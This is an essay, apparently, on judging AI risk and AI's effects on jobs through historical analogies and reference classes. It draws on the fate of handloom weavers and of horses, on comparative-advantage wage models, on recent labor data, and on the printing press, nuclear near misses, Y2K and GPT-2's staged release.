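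Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked whether the selection of observers could undermine this result. Suppose the natural risk of extinction was very high, and the ability to do science comes from a lucky step that could happen at any time. The few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so early, so their scientists would look back on a short past. Human scientists look back on a long one, which is still evidence against a high risk. In this model, correcting for the selection of observers never more than doubles the upper limit on the risk. The bias becomes severe only if science must take a nearly fixed amount of time to develop, which the team considers implausible.

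The same reasoning partly restores the value of the hundred inventions as evidence. People could have made such a list soon after the invention of writing, so if inventions were very dangerous, most people who ever made one would have had a short list. Ours is fairly long, which is evidence that the inventions already on it were not very dangerous. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that they can offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war, and superintelligent AI would be another.

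### Choosing the class

These numbers conflict because of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers, marathon runners and 50-year-old women have different death rates, and she belongs to all three groups. Combining the descriptions makes the class more relevant but leaves fewer people in it, and a complete description would fit only her.

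It might seem that only people who define probability as a frequency need to worry about this. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability face it as well, unless they put so few limits on probabilities that they give no guidance. Alexander's reply to Cowen contains an example. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knows nothing about the future could ask whether humanity will die out or survive, and get 50%, or whether it will die out, decline, stay much the same or flourish, and get 25%. (Alexander doesn't get his own 33% this way.)

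Alan Hájek answers by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of catastrophe can be low given that AI is a major invention and high given that AI is a more capable species, without contradiction. This resolves the logical puzzle, but people still have to decide which probability to act on.

An insurer can choose between classifications by checking which ones work across thousands of predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. Participants in forecasting tournaments can also learn which reference classes work, because although they always have several to choose from, their predictions are scored frequently. People forecasting human extinction have no such series of scored predictions to learn from.

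Without such feedback, people tend to answer one reference class with another, and each side thinks the other picked its class to suit its conclusion. Alexander notes that members of the LessWrong forum call this "reference class tennis" and advise against it. He thinks choosing between base rates for AI requires as much argument as predicting what AI will do.

It is harder to choose a class of past cases to fit a prior view when those cases are about as similar to the new case as they are to each other. Home renovations are this similar, so past overruns are a good guide to the next one. Neither of the classes used for AI, past technologies and past species, clearly meets this standard. An AI agent that plans its own work differs from a printing press in a way that radios and cars don't, and it differs from every species in history because people design and train it.

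Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, thought the term "outside view" made such disputes worse. In psychology, taking the inside view means predicting from the details of a case, while taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases (the reference class) turned out. The EA Forum traces the distinction to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that people now used the term for almost anything, including trusting experts, extending a trend and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Calling the other methods "outside view" gave them credibility that reference classes had earned in forecasting research.

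Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using both terms and name the method they are using. He distinguishes "analogy" from "reference class forecasting" because an analogy can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By this standard, the printing press and the extinct mammoths are analogies for AI. He also quotes someone who said that people must rely on the outside view to understand AI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there were many past takeoffs to count.

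One reviewer objected that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term permanently, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this moderate version "very sensible" but stood by his original proposal. The moderate version seems sufficient here, as long as a person who cites "the outside view" on AI can say which cases they counted.

### How far one case should move an estimate

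Laplace's rule gives a rough answer to how much one disaster should count against many false alarms. Consider a disaster that leaves survivors to do the calculation, such as an invention that kills a tenth of humanity, and suppose a hundred inventions have passed without one. The estimated chance that the next invention causes such a disaster falls from 50% before any cases to just under 1% after those hundred. One more harmless invention would lower the estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while one disaster would raise it to about 1.9%.

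The disaster would therefore move the estimate about a hundred times as far as another harmless case, but it wouldn't come close to canceling the hundred harmless cases before it. The two effects differ only because disasters are rare in the class. If half of the hundred inventions had been disasters, one more disaster and one more harmless invention would move the estimate equally far.

Proof that a disaster can happen is most useful against a plan that works only if the disaster is impossible. After Castle Bravo, nobody could responsibly plan a bomb test assuming that the designers' yield estimate had to be right. But Castle Bravo is no help in judging whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 30%.

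A base rate gives a starting number, but it doesn't establish that AI belongs in the class. Someone who starts at 1% because of the harmless inventions needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 10%, the low end of Hinton's range. Someone who starts at 80% because of the giant mammals needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 in favor of safety to fall to 10%. Most of that evidence would have to come from AI itself, since both have already counted the history they consider relevant.

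## Will workers go the way of the weavers or of the horses?

People who disagree about AI and jobs also choose different historical analogies. Economists who expect workers to adapt point to the weavers of the Industrial Revolution, whose trade collapsed while total British employment kept growing. People who fear that AI will make most human work worthless point to horses, whose labor stayed in high demand through a century and a half of new machines until engines replaced almost all of it. Both analogies are about work and pay, so someone could expect most human work to become worthless and still think existential catastrophe unlikely. Economists understand fairly well why the two cases ended differently, so it is possible to say what would have to be true of AI for each to apply.

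### What happened to the weavers

In 1811 stocking knitters around Nottingham began smashing the frames on which employers made cheap, low-quality stockings. They signed their threats with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks spread to Yorkshire, where cloth finishers broke shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills that used power looms. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

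The handloom weavers lost their living more slowly. A cotton weaver who earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 earned about 6 in the 1830s. Much of that fall came before power looms were common, because thousands of people had crowded into a trade that was easy to learn. Power looms then eliminated most of the jobs. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 40,000 by 1850.

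Other workers did better, though not at first. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages then caught up, and by 1900 ordinary workers were far better off than their great-grandparents.

Economists use the name "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labor-saving machines cause lasting mass unemployment. The name is a little unfair to the Luddites, who worried about their own trades and were largely right. A weaver who was 20 in 1805 was 55 by 1840, so the recovery came too late to help him.

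The charge of fallacy depends on what happens to the money a machine saves. Suppose a yard of cloth takes an hour to weave and customers buy 1,000 yards a week. A power loom cuts the work to 15 minutes a yard. If customers still bought 1,000 yards, weaving would need only 250 hours instead of 1,000. But competition lowers the price of cloth, so people who owned one shirt buy a second. If sales rise to 6,000 yards, weaving needs 1,500 hours, and the industry employs more people than before.

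In Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht draws on James Bessen's research to explain that the power loom made cloth so cheap that textile employment grew for decades. Eventually people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further automation reduced the number of jobs. The same thing later happened in steel and cars.

When cloth gets cheaper and customers have enough of it, they spend their savings on something else, which somebody has to produce. In 1929 most American consumer spending went to physical goods, but today about two-thirds goes to services. Machines also create new tasks, such as repairing looms or driving trains. It is therefore a mistake, known as the lump-of-labor fallacy, to assume that the world needs a fixed amount of work. But neither mechanism guarantees that a person will be the cheapest way to do the new work.

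### What happened to the horses

Horses benefited from the same mechanisms for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that England's great age of canals began around 1750. A horse towing a barge can move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to need far fewer horses. But cheap transport led people to ship much more, and overall demand for horses held steady or grew.

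Railways looked like a worse threat to horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. One coach owner predicted "annihilation". But trains could not collect goods from a farm or deliver them to a shop, so every new line created short journeys for horses. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces. Anyone judging the horse's prospects by its record in 1900 would have found 150 years of mistaken warnings that it would be replaced.

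The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually go everywhere a horse could. Early tractors were clumsy, and a 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. But manufacturers kept improving tractors until horses were cheaper for only a few jobs.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to these horses in 1966, and again in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10% after rising from one recession to the next. He pointed out that horses had remained indispensable through decades of rapid progress before becoming obsolete. Unemployment soon fell, and it has been well below its 1982 peak in most years since. Many economists now cite his warning as another failed prediction, though its failure to come true in forty years doesn't show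 that his reasoning was wrong.

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the comparison in a short essay in December 2025 to argue that machines can improve steadily and still overtake people suddenly. Engines improved steadily for two centuries with little effect on horses, he wrote, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs also improved steadily for decades, but they went from usually losing to grandmasters to usually beating them within about ten years. Within about six months, Jones had seen Anthropic's model Claude take over much of his own work answering colleagues' questions.

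His figure for horses is too high. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the horse population 70% below its peak in 1950 and 85% below in 1960, and the US Department of Agriculture's counts of horses and mules on farms agree closely:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change from the 1918 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million | |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | −28% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −46% |
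| 1950 | 7.8 million | −71% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | −88% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by about 59%. It did eventually fall by nearly 90%, but over about forty years instead of twenty. The correction doesn't affect Leontief's point that the horses' jobs disappeared in the end, but it weakens Jones's point about speed, because farmers could manage a decline of 4% or 5% a year mostly by not replacing old animals. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that in 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that left farms. AI could still spread faster than tractors did, because a company can copy software without building a new machine for each farm.

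### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Many economists think the horse argument overlooks comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than another worker or a machine would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse at every task. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that the law of comparative advantage "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful ...", however capable robots become.

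Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or settle 20 customer complaints in a day, while a person can write 1 report or settle 2 complaints. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each complaint it settles, while the person gives up only half a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in settling complaints.

A company has one such AI and 20 complaints a day. Without the person, the AI spends the whole day on complaints and writes no reports. If the person takes 2 of the complaints, the AI has a tenth of its day free and writes 10 reports. If reports sell for $30 each, the person adds $300 a day, and the company could pay a daily wage of up to $300.

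In this example there is only one AI, so its time is valuable. If the company can run as many copies as it likes, it can settle the 2 extra complaints by running another copy for a tenth of a day, and it will not pay a person more than that cost to settle them. Competition also drives the price of a report down to its production cost, which is a hundredth of the cost of running a copy for a day.

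| Cost of running one AI for a day | Price of a report | Most a company would pay a person for a day |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $30 | $300 |
| $300 | $3 | $30 |
| $30 | $0.30 | $3 |

Suppose a person needs $40 a day to live. Once a copy of the AI costs less than $400 a day, the highest possible wage for that person is below $40. The person still has a comparative advantage in complaints in every row, because they give up half a report per complaint and the AI gives up five. A company would therefore still hire the person at some wage, but that wage would be too low to live on.

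More generally, suppose a copy of the AI costs *c* a day and, in the task where the person does best, the person produces a fraction *r* of what the AI does. The person's daily wage then can't exceed *c* × *r*. In the example, *r* is one-tenth. Wages stay high if *r* stays high, or if something keeps copies expensive, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing, because each acre it plows takes the place of 5 ton-miles of its own hauling but frees the tractor to haul 10 more. But if the farmer earns less from those 10 ton-miles than the horse costs to feed and keep, the farmer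 is better off without the horse.

The cost of living can also fall, which ought to help. Tractors made hay cheaper, and its price halved between 1910 and 1930. This slowed the horse's decline but didn't stop it. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, probably didn't fall nearly as much. AI could lower people's costs more broadly than the tractor lowered a horse's. If food and rent fell as fast as the wages in the table, a person who could live on the wage in the first row could also live on the wage in the last. But food and housing need land and energy, and data centers compete for both.

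### Were engines a better replacement than AI will be?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2025 that people are in a much better position than horses were. In his view, engines were close to a perfect substitute for horses, one that can replace them in every use at the same rate, because an engine was about a hundred times better than a horse at everything the horse did. AI's advantage over people is less even. It may be worth a thousand people at one kind of work and only two at another, so people can specialize where its advantage is smallest, and they will produce more when there is more AI to work alongside.

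Albrecht makes a similar objection in *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*. He accepts that workers would be finished if AI were a perfect substitute, but observes that this assumption "does almost all the analytical work". The piece is the opening of his essay and appeared on TOTM, the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization.

But the horse argument does not need that assumption. In the table, AI was 100 times as good as a person at reports and only 10 times as good at complaints, so it was not a perfect substitute, and the wage still fell to $3. Employers will stop hiring people if AI is cheaper in every task, even if it is only slightly cheaper in some. Engines were not perfect substitutes for horses either. A horse can find its own food, reproduce and avoid ditches, and a 1940s tractor could do none of these. Tabarrok concedes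 that AI could make whatever people produce so abundant that its price falls faster than their output rises.

The objection holds for any task in which AI can't replace a person at any price. If customers will accept only a human therapist, cheap AI copies won't directly lower therapists' wages, however many there are.

### Can people use machines in a way horses could not?

Tabarrok next argues that technology and capital, meaning equipment of all kinds, make people more productive. A farmer, unlike a horse, can drive a tractor, so farmers still earn a good living even though food is cheap. If AI leads to many new inventions and much investment, each worker will have better tools and could earn more.

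Horses did gain from some equipment, since a horse towing a barge was using a canal. The improvement lasted until investors had something better to do with their money than help horses pull. The same could happen to people, and the author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a model of how. Output comes from people working with equipment and from machines working alone:

*Y* = *H* × *L*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3) + *R* × *M*

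Here *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the equipment they use, and *M* is equipment that needs no workers. *H* measures how productive workers and their equipment are together, and *R* measures how productive the automated equipment is. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so if *R* rises, they buy automated equipment instead of equipment for workers until both earn the same return. The wage is then proportional to *H* × √(*H*/*R*).

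The wage therefore rises with *H* but falls with *R*, and it declines unless *H* grows at least a third as fast as *R*. Suppose *R* grows at 10% a year and *H* at 1.5%, about the pace the author treats as normal. The wage would fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in about 25 years. If *H* grew at 4% instead, the wage would rise. Tabarrok could be right that AI will make people more productive, but wages could still fall if AI raises the productivity of machines working without people much faster.

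Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI risk analogies, took a middle position. He agreed with Tabarrok that human labor would not become worthless, but thought its value could well fall below what people need to live. He thought the same AI could also speed up innovation enough to more than make up for that loss.

### Who owns the machines?

Tabarrok also points out that humans own AI, so somebody will receive the income it produces and may spend it on a live concert, a handmade table or a nurse who listens. Horses had no such protection, because the people who profited from tractors did not spend the money on things only horses could provide, apart from racing and pony rides.

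This is a real difference, but it protects owners better than workers. Someone with shares in an AI company could live well without a wage, while someone without shares would depend on owners wanting human services, or on taxes and government payments. The argument also assumes that people stay in charge of the machines. An optimist who thinks AI will remain controllable can reasonably assume this, but the argument can't reassure a pessimist who accepts the gorilla problem, because the pessimist expects people to lose control of property along with everything else.

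### What would it take for nobody to need workers?

Albrecht starts from the other end and asks in Economic Forces what a complete collapse of human work would require. He defines it as zero demand for labor, which means that no dollar anyone spends would pass through a human hand at any stage. A cup of coffee involves a barista, a roaster, a truck driver, a farmer and whoever built the truck. All of them would have to go, and so would their counterparts behind every other product. (This way of tracing work through supply chains is Leontief's own, and it made him famous.)

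He finds this very hard to believe. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to things like surgery, elder care, skilled trades and live performance, where human labor makes up at least 30% of the cost. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income. He adds that a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money.

The calculation shows that demand for workers is unlikely to fall to zero, but zero is the wrong threshold, because the fear is that pay will fall too low to live on, and that could happen long before demand disappears. America still had about 3 million horses and mules on its farms in 1960, so Albrecht's definition would exclude even the horses. American workers now receive about 55% of national income. If that share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about twelvefold to keep their total pay the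 same, which would take 73 years at 3.5% a year.

The 15% is also an assumption. Albrecht takes seriously the economist Philip Trammell's case against it. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new things to buy, each of which competes with whatever people make. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market has fallen from half to less than a fifth, though plenty of people still like it. Concerts would likewise compete for people's evenings with AI entertainment that may be better.

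Against this, Albrecht cites evidence that richer people choose to buy more services. One study attributes over 75% of the shift from farming to manufacturing to services to rising incomes and less than a quarter to changing prices. In experiments, people also valued art more when they learned others could not have the same piece. The premium was 44% for human-made art and 21% for AI-generated art. This is fairly good evidence that people like human work for its own sake, but the services people bought in the past had no cheap machine competitor. When people spent more on restaurants and nurses, they may have wanted food and care more than they wanted a human to provide them.

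### The condition that separates the two cases

Optimists and pessimists about jobs can agree on the history, but they disagree about whether the pattern will continue. The power loom was cheaper than a person at weaving, but a person could leave weaving for other work that no machine did as cheaply and that paid enough to support a family. Horses had little other work to move to, because by 1960 engines were cheaper at nearly all the paid work a horse could do.

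The analogy with horses applies if AI can do, for less than a living wage, nearly all the work that people will pay for. The analogy with weavers applies if people are still cheaper, or customers still insist on them, in enough work to employ a country's workforce. A few thousand well-paid jobs for musicians would not be enough. We can't learn from the weavers or the horses which condition AI will meet, because that depends on how many tasks AI learns, how much each copy costs to run and what people with money want to buy.

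Handloom weavers lived through forty bad years before most British workers saw much benefit. If AI moves through occupations faster than people can retrain, many workers could suffer as the weavers did, even if the economists are right about the long run.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to forecast how AI will affect the American economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (generalists whose forecasts in scored tournaments have been unusually accurate) and 401 members of the public. They completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, taking about eight hours on average.

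Participants considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. On average the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

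The main measure of work was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It is now 62%. The median economist expected it to fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario and to 59.2% in the slow scenario, where the decline is mainly due to an aging population. The researchers attribute the difference of 4.2 percentage points to AI. They describe it as roughly half the decline in the rapid scenario, though it is 60%, and as equivalent to about 10 million jobs.

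A fall from 62% to 55% is large, but it means losing about one worker in nine, whereas nearly nine in ten horses disappeared. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected unemployment of only 6% and a typical household income of $100,000 in 2050, up from about $81,000 in 2023 after inflation. Workers' share of national income would fall to 45%. This forecast is much closer to the history of the weavers, with some people leaving work for good and most of the rest better off.

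The economists were much less certain than a reader would guess from the medians. When the researchers combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 in the rapid scenario, the middle 80% ran from about 45% to 65%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

To test whether the economists disagreed about AI or about economics, Karger and colleagues then split the total spread of the forecasts into its sources. For participation in 2050, 57% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario, and 40% came from economists expecting different outcomes from the same scenario. Disagreement about how far AI will progress accounted for only 0.2%, and the rest was individual uncertainty about which scenario would happen. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that the dispute was about AI, not economics,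 but these results suggest the opposite.

The finding fits the argument about weavers and horses, in which both sides can imagine the same capable machine and disagree about what employers will do with it. However, "surpasses people at most tasks" could describe very different machines. The survey counted an ability as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. One economist may have pictured AI at about the price of a worker and another at a thousandth of it, and the horse argument depends heavily on that difference. In the study, this difference would count as a disagreement about economics, although it is partly about AI. The researchers acknowledge that people could have read the scenarios differently, but they found from the written explanations that most had similar machines in mind. Their calculation also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it can't detect disagreement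 over which is more likely.

The sample is also limited, since only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. Economists who explained why they expected modest growth often compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, so their forecasts partly reflect their choice of precedent and are not independent evidence for it.

### What the jobs figures show so far

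Both sides can cite the latest American jobs figures. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Unemployment also fell, to 4.0%, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes this largely to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3% in twelve months, while prices rose 3.7%. Rainey quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, and another who called it "shockingly weak".

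Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, warns against reading much into one month. He doubts that the labor force is really shrinking and notes that the share of people of prime working age with jobs held steady at 80.7%. If AI were already doing to workers in general what tractors did to horses, that share should be falling.

The evidence of harm is clearer among people starting out in office work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. This gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it has widened steadily since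 the researchers first reported it in August 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic, again mainly because employers are not hiring. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

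Brynjolfsson and his colleagues checked several such explanations. The gap they found remained after they excluded technology companies and allowed for interest rates and remote work, but it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. They call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Danish data that Karger and colleagues discuss are a further reason for caution, because young workers there saw similar declines regardless of whether their employers had adopted AI.

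In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same problem in a government survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the researchers counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

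These results are compatible. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer and now works in a hospital office widens the gap in the payroll study but is not unemployed. An optimist can say that the weavers' children also found work in other trades. Judging whether that comparison is fair would require data on the graduates' pay and prospects in their new jobs, which unemployment figures don't measure.

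A pessimist can reply that horses were also doing well at this stage. The first gasoline tractor appeared in 1892, and the number of horses and mules on American farms kept growing for another 26 years. The later decline probably came through fewer new horses, much as the present one is coming through fewer new hires. But hiring also slows when an ordinary occupation shrinks, so this similarity is only weak evidence for the horse analogy over the weaver analogy.

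Most of these figures are about equally likely under either analogy, so they do little to help us choose between them. The most useful finding is probably from Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who report that employment of young workers has fallen mainly in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people. In occupations where AI mostly helps people do their work, they find that employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. These occupations are the human equivalent of the short journeys that railways created for horses, which lasted until trucks took them over.

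## How can one episode reassure some people and alarm others?

The same employment figures can encourage someone who thinks of the weavers and worry someone who thinks of the horses. Some historical episodes are just as ambiguous, and both optimists and pessimists cite them. The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about which outcome to measure, over what period and for whom, whether to credit a good result to precautions, and how to count near misses.

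### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible in Mainz around 1455. The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that western European presses produced about 12.6 million books by 1500, more than twice as many as scribes copied in the whole fifteenth century.

Optimists point to what people learned from these books. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that print helped make modern science possible. An astronomer such as Tycho Brahe could compare Ptolemy with Copernicus at his own desk, and readers who found mistakes could get them corrected in the next edition. More people also learned to read. David Cressy estimated that about 30% of Englishmen could sign their names in the early 1640s, and about 60% a century later.

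Pessimists can point to Heinrich Kramer, a German friar who hunted witches. In 1485 the local bishop stopped his trials in Innsbruck and told him to leave. Kramer then wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual on how to find and try witches, and printers issued more than a dozen editions by 1520. European courts eventually executed some 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft, about three-quarters of them women. Kerice Doten-Snitker and two colleagues studied 553 central European cities and link the spread of the trials to such manuals and to the example of neighboring cities. Printers also sold hundreds of thousands of Martin Luther's pamphlets, and more than a century of religious conflict followed. The last and worst of the German wars, from 1618 to 1648, killed several million people.

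Whether the printing press looks good or bad depends on when one judges it and whose fortunes one counts. People would have had good reason to call it a calamity in 1648 and a blessing in 1848. A woman burned in 1600 got nothing from the science of 1700, just as higher wages came too late for the handloom weavers. Tyler Cowen accepts that the press did both harm and good and would still choose to have it, judging by its total effect over five centuries.

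Both readings assume that the press caused what followed, but each has a counterexample. The Hussites of Bohemia fought a long religious war from 1419, decades before Gutenberg printed anything. Chinese printers had by then been producing books for centuries without setting off a scientific revolution. The press probably made both science and religious war easier, but other conditions determined how much of each there was in Europe.

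The printing press gives neither side evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Nobody in 1455 had a reason to think that books could kill everyone, so humanity's survival did not test a prediction of extinction.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. Many well-informed people expected otherwise. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. The race continued for another three decades without a nuclear attack. Optimists conclude that governments can live with a terrible technology for a long time.

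Pessimists point to the near misses. On November 9, 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer who reviewed the accident eight years later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

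Even the official records can support both readings. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart investigated the false warnings of Soviet missile attack in 1979 and 1980, and concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machines' mistakes. A pessimist would say that people caught the mistakes when the United States and the Soviet Union were not about to fight, and might not have caught them in a crisis.

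An article by IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, explains why such lapses matter even when they do no harm. A guard who is drunk on duty at a weapons store usually causes no trouble, because on most nights nobody tries to break in. But nobody knows in advance on which night someone will try, so every lapse has to count.

The choice of period also matters. Suppose the risk of nuclear war has been 1% a year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would then be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%, so the absence of nuclear war so far is quite compatible with that risk. At the same rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years is about 63%. Someone planning for next year may therefore find the risk tolerable, while someone thinking about their grandchildren finds it alarming.

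Scholars also disagree about what caused the long peace between the great powers. The historian John Lewis Gaddis gives nuclear weapons part of the credit, because they made leaders cautious. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the memory of the Second World War would have been enough without nuclear weapons. If Gaddis is right, the weapons restrained leaders because they understood exactly how they would suffer. An AI would not frighten its builders in the same way if they expected it to be safe.

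### The year 2000 bug

Programmers used to save memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. A program that subtracted 55 from 00 to find the age of someone born in 1955 would have got minus 55. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion finding and fixing such errors.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Planes flew and banks opened. But the United States lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Many people decided that the experts had frightened everyone for nothing, while a US Senate committee titled its final report "Crisis Averted".

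The dispute over Y2K is almost entirely about whether the repairs prevented serious failures. The New Year would have been quiet if the danger was never real, but also if it was real and the repairs worked. Telling which explanation is right requires looking at what happened to computers that nobody repaired.

The economist John Quiggin made that comparison in 2005, arguing that countries such as Italy and Russia, and many small businesses everywhere, had done little and came through about as well as the rest, which meant that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the effort reply that these places relied less on computers, and that many of them ran American software whose makers had already fixed it. Both points seem right. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that people spent too much on minor systems, but it provides little evidence about the central computers of large banks, because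 no large bank left those alone.

Tests that companies ran before the deadline are better evidence about important systems. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its assembly plants, the security system reportedly shut down and wouldn't let anyone out. Engineers who saw failures like this had reason to believe in the danger, whatever happened on New Year's Day. So the bug was real and the repairs mattered, but that doesn't justify every dollar spent.

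### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a version 8% of the full model's size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of full size in May, a half-size version in August and the full model in November. By then, the company had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far."

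People disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity that also made OpenAI's work harder to check. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it as practice in handling risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

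It is hard to credit the precaution with preventing misuse. Several outside researchers rebuilt the model in whole or in part before November, although one of them, Conor Leahy, decided not to publish his copy after talking to OpenAI. When the full model came out, ending the precaution, no wave of abuse followed. The year 2000 bug doesn't allow a similar comparison of what happened with and without the precaution.

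But the fear had some basis. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Readers surveyed by a team at Cornell gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. They had given the half-size model 6.72, however, so holding back the full model added little safety, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release it.

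Delaying GPT-2's release set some people back more than others. OpenAI lost a few months of openness. Vanya Cohen, who recreated the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw a benefit that didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He said AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them if none existed.

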